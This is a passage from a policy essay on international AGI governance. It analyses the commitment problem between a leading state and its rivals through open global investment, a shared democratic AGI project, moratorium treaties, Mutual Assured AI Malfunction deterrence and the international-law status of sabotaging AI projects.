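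If the rival gets 30 when the leader keeps its promise and 5 when it doesn't, waiting is better than sabotage as long as the rival thinks the leader is more than 60 percent likely to keep it. So even an unreliable legal constraint could prevent the sabotage. The leader could also promise only 21, which would reduce its gain from a breach to 16, but the rival would then have to be about 94 percent sure that the leader would keep its promise.

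The leader could also hand over 16 before gaining its advantage and concede 5 afterwards, which would give the rival 21 without requiring it to trust anyone. But the rival might take the 16 and sabotage the project anyway. Shares in the project would discourage sabotage, which would make them worthless, but they would keep their value only if the leader honoured them later. Gold or machinery would be safer from the leader but would give the rival no reason to leave the project alone.

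### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies build AGI and sell shares to investors all over the world, including rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. It could put these promises into treaties. Bostrom expects long-established property rights to be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI.

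Investment treaties often let foreign shareholders take a government to arbitration, but shareholders who win may struggle to collect. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion for expropriating it. Russia hasn't paid, and the shareholders have spent years trying to seize its property abroad. A dominant state might keep no property abroad for creditors to seize.

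Bostrom therefore adds physical safeguards. The company would place some data centres and model weights abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. Remote kill switches could give foreign countries some control over data centres on American soil. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, it would take six countries withholding their messages to stop the machines.

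Before the leading state has its advantage, this arrangement is close to the forfeit that the promise of 30 needs. It works as long as the state depends on machines that others can seize or stop. But the state could gradually move the work home, remove the switches or build new data centres without them. Foreign investors would have to act at the first sign of this, because if they waited until someone confiscated their shares, the switches might no longer control anything important. A treaty could help by making the removal of a switch a breach in itself.

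Once the host country has the advantage, enforcement would come mostly from inside that country. Bostrom hopes that influential shareholders would oppose confiscation because they would lose money too. But the government could confiscate only the foreign shares and leave its own citizens' holdings alone, or even increase them. American investors might then have little reason to object.

Bostrom says that the open investment model is mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and he compares it with realistic alternatives. Open investment looks better than a national American project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. But he accepts that rivals might continue their own programmes even if they trusted American property law, because the United States could still refuse to sell them its best AI. Dividends would not adequately compensate a government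 that fears losing its independence.

### Benefit sharing

A benefit-sharing agreement can also cover countries that are too poor to buy shares. In return for part of the benefits, they might agree not to race or interfere with the leader's project. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that states behind in AI may expect the leader to abandon its promises as the gap grows.

Before the advantage exists, a country can enforce the bargain if it has something to withhold, such as minerals, chip-making equipment or an AI programme it could restart. Many poor countries have none of these and would need richer states to bargain for them from the start.

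Once the leading state has its advantage, generosity might be enough to make it keep its promise, because the promised share could cost a very rich state almost nothing. But Bostrom doubts that governments would find this realistic enough to hold off on desperate measures beforehand. He is probably right, and a rival that doesn't expect the leader to be generous may attack even if the leader would have kept its promise.

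Some benefits are also harder to take back than others. A country that uses the leader's AI over the internet loses access as soon as the leader cuts the connection. Access is more secure if the country has its own copy of a useful model and the computers to run it, but then the leader can't easily withdraw a dangerous model either. Agreements could therefore provide copies of safer systems early on, such as ones for medicine or farming, though these would do little for a country's security.

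### A shared AGI project

In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* added detail to the plan for a coalition of democracies. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

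Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would put half its data centres outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has created AGI.

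Before the advantage, the founders could also enforce the agreement by withholding chip-making equipment, which the United States could not replace quickly.

The safeguards look weaker once the advantage exists. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls the machines may get a chance to copy it. Engineers who have built one system could also train another. Splitting the weights would therefore protect the partners only temporarily. But that time could matter a great deal if the United States still needed its partners' factories, because then only the coalition as a whole would have the decisive advantage.

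Countries outside the project would get much less protection. Those that stopped training frontier models would share 10 percent of the equity with other countries in good standing. They would also get cheap but restricted access to the AI and a promise that members would not use it against their sovereignty. They would hold no keys, so they could not stop the members from breaking that promise if all the members wanted to, though disagreement among the members might.

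Forethought's draft treaty sets up interim arrangements and requires definitive ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The most important negotiation could therefore take place after power has shifted towards the United States. The weaker founders would be wiser to settle their voting rights and control of the switches before AGI.

### Treaties that halt superintelligence

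A treaty that stops states from building superhuman AI is meant to prevent the shift in power. If it works, nobody gains a decisive advantage, and every party can still punish a breach by resuming its own programme. Unlike the other proposals, this answers the commitment problem, because nobody has to trust a state that has already become dominant.

A promise made before any state has superhuman AI requires each party to trust that the others aren't building it in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They say a treaty would be "toothless" without verification and the threat of force. They have a good point about verification, but states have accepted limits on useful weapons before, and they themselves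 praise the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for keeping both superpowers vulnerable.

A treaty has to expose a breach while other states can still respond. If a forbidden project needed ten months to produce a decisive advantage, and other states needed three months to stop it, inspectors would have to find it within seven. Negotiators used similar reasoning in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Its limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

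AI would probably make this harder. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, so a secret project might fit into a smaller building each year. The treaty would have to lower its limits regularly to keep up. If a cheating state reached a decisive advantage, the other parties would have few ways left to enforce the halt.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of trust. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals because it may subdue them if it controls the system, and everyone may die if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even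 after being attacked.

The threats escalate. Rivals would first spy on the project, then secretly degrade it, for example by blackmailing an insider to tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often. They might then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert steps to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think hiding the project underground would be a poor defence, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

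MAIM does not solve the commitment problem, but it uses the rival's ability to sabotage as a standing threat. In the earlier example, the leader would get 40 after sabotage, so if it were certain of sabotage, it would prefer a slower joint programme that gave it 50.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tests the claim that MAIM is already the default, with the United States as leader and China as rival. He divides the argument into the claims that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it will then delay the American project by at least six months, and that the United States will back down. He gives these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the ones before it, for a combined probability of about 25 percent. The numbers are his personal judgment,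 but they are a useful check on the argument.

Delaney thinks China would have good reason not to trust American promises. As a partial remedy, he suggests instructing American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any replacement that lacks the same rule. But China might still hold back, either because it feared a nuclear war or expected to catch up.

Critics also point out that AI development has no obvious red line. The United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that an unclear line can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft, but it would probably go further if it knew that nobody would shoot.

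Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that progress in chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary. But it also notes that a race carries its own risk of escalation, and that deterrence might give researchers more time to make AI safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but will be stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects.

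The critics are probably right that MAIM wouldn't last for decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't want it to. It is more plausible as a short-term danger. Delaney described physical attacks on an adversary's civilian AI projects as far outside accepted behaviour, but by March 2026 Iran had struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banks in the Emirates had outages and that Amazon advised customers to move their operations elsewhere. The strikes were part of a wider bombardment, so they show that states will attack data centres during a war, but not that they would start a war to slow down AI.

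### Whether the sabotage would be lawful

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine a plan to slow China's AI programme by corrupting its data. They conclude that this would probably not be a use of force and that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such. They don't cover physical strikes, which are much harder to justify legally.

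| Action | Likely legal position | Possible justification |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on the project | No general ban | Usually none needed |
| Corrupting training data | Probably not force, but may be unlawful intervention | Countermeasure, if the project broke an international obligation |
| Wrecking cooling or power equipment by cyberattack | May be force if the damage is serious | If it is force, self-defence or Security Council authorisation |
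| Firing missiles at a data centre | Force | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |

Corn and Jensen say that corrupting data might become unlawful intervention if the aim was to dictate China's choices. A government that quietly slowed a rival's project might argue that it was coercing nobody. But MAIM relies on deterrence, which requires the rival to know about the threat and change its policy in response, and that looks much more like coercion. The UN Charter also forbids threats of force. In 1996 the ICJ said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, so a government could break the law by threatening a missile strike that it never launched.

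Self-defence would be the main argument for a strike. The Charter's text requires an armed attack, but ARROWS's *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a guide on a law firm's website, says states increasingly accept self-defence against threatened attacks too. Many governments still reject this. Those that accept it usually require the attack to be imminent, and Corn and Jensen think China's AI development is extremely unlikely to meet that standard.

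A threatened state could argue that waiting would leave it helpless. Some lawyers measure imminence by the last chance to mount an effective defence, but they also require evidence that the other state has committed itself to attacking, and a training run could just as well be meant for medicine or industry. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it said it had to act before Iraq could build a bomb, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A strike on a data centre would probably be even harder to justify without evidence of a plan to use the AI in an attack.

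Just Security analyses Iran's strikes on data centres under the law that governs conduct in war and leaves open whether Iran could lawfully resort to force. Even in a lawful war, an army must judge whether a data centre is a military target and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. These judgements are hard when the same building serves banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has breached an obligation to it, and building powerful AI usually breaches none. Corn and Jensen therefore doubt that countermeasures would justify sabotaging Chinese research. A treaty limiting training runs would create such an obligation. If one party exceeded the limit, another could respond with proportionate, non-forcible sabotage, preferably by pausing the forbidden run rather than destroying the only copy of the model. Without a treaty, a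 plea of necessity would rarely justify sabotage either.

The parties could also consent in advance to having their data centres halted. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a joint off-switch as one way to make MAIM more stable. If a treaty let other states use the switch on agreed conditions, they could do so without breaking the law. This might affect the training run in the same way as a cyberattack, but the leading state would have much less reason to treat it as an act of war.

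### Whether law would change what rivals do

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM only requires states to recognise their situation, without lengthy treaty negotiations. A treaty would add nothing if rivals would sabotage the same projects at the same time without one. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend inspections and formal understandings not to fortify data centres. These measures are easier to maintain when governments have written down what each side must do.

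A treaty with clear terms could help supply the missing red line by capping the computing power used in a training run, while exempting ordinary services such as chatbots. Governments could announce their own limits without a treaty, but each would choose a limit that suited it, and others might not know whether it was serious. An agreed cap makes a mistaken attack less likely. It also lets third countries see who broke the agreement, which would help them decide whether to join sanctions.

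Inspections could prevent sabotage as well as prompt it. In the earlier example, the rival waits if it thinks the promise is more than 60 percent likely to hold. If reliable inspections raise its estimate from 50 to 70 percent, the treaty has prevented the attack. Inspections would have to cover the kill switches and foreign data centres too, because a leader preparing to break its promise would probably deal with these before it stopped paying.

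A treaty can also make it a breach to refuse inspectors, so that other states can act without first finding a secret project. If the leading state expelled inspectors in the second month of a ten-month project, its rivals would have about eight months to respond before the project was finished. Without a duty to admit inspectors, the expulsion might look like an ordinary diplomatic quarrel, and governments that wanted to avoid trouble could treat it as one.

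A finding of breach can also encourage an unlawful attack. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iran had broken its duties to the agency's inspectors, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel had been preparing for much longer, so the finding probably didn't cause the attack, and it didn't make the attack lawful. But it gave Israel a better public argument for attacking. An AI treaty should therefore set out what the parties may do after a breach, starting with an urgent inspection and a pause, and leave the use of force to the UN Charter.

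These provisions would have an effect of their own only if they operated quickly. The South China Sea case took about three and a half years from claim to award, and a permanent member can block Security Council action. An AI treaty would need a small technical body that could declare a breach within days, without the accused state's vote, and the parties would have to agree beforehand that the declaration allowed them to use the off-switch. They would also have to agree to these terms while the leading state still needed something from the others, because it would have little reason to accept such a body later.
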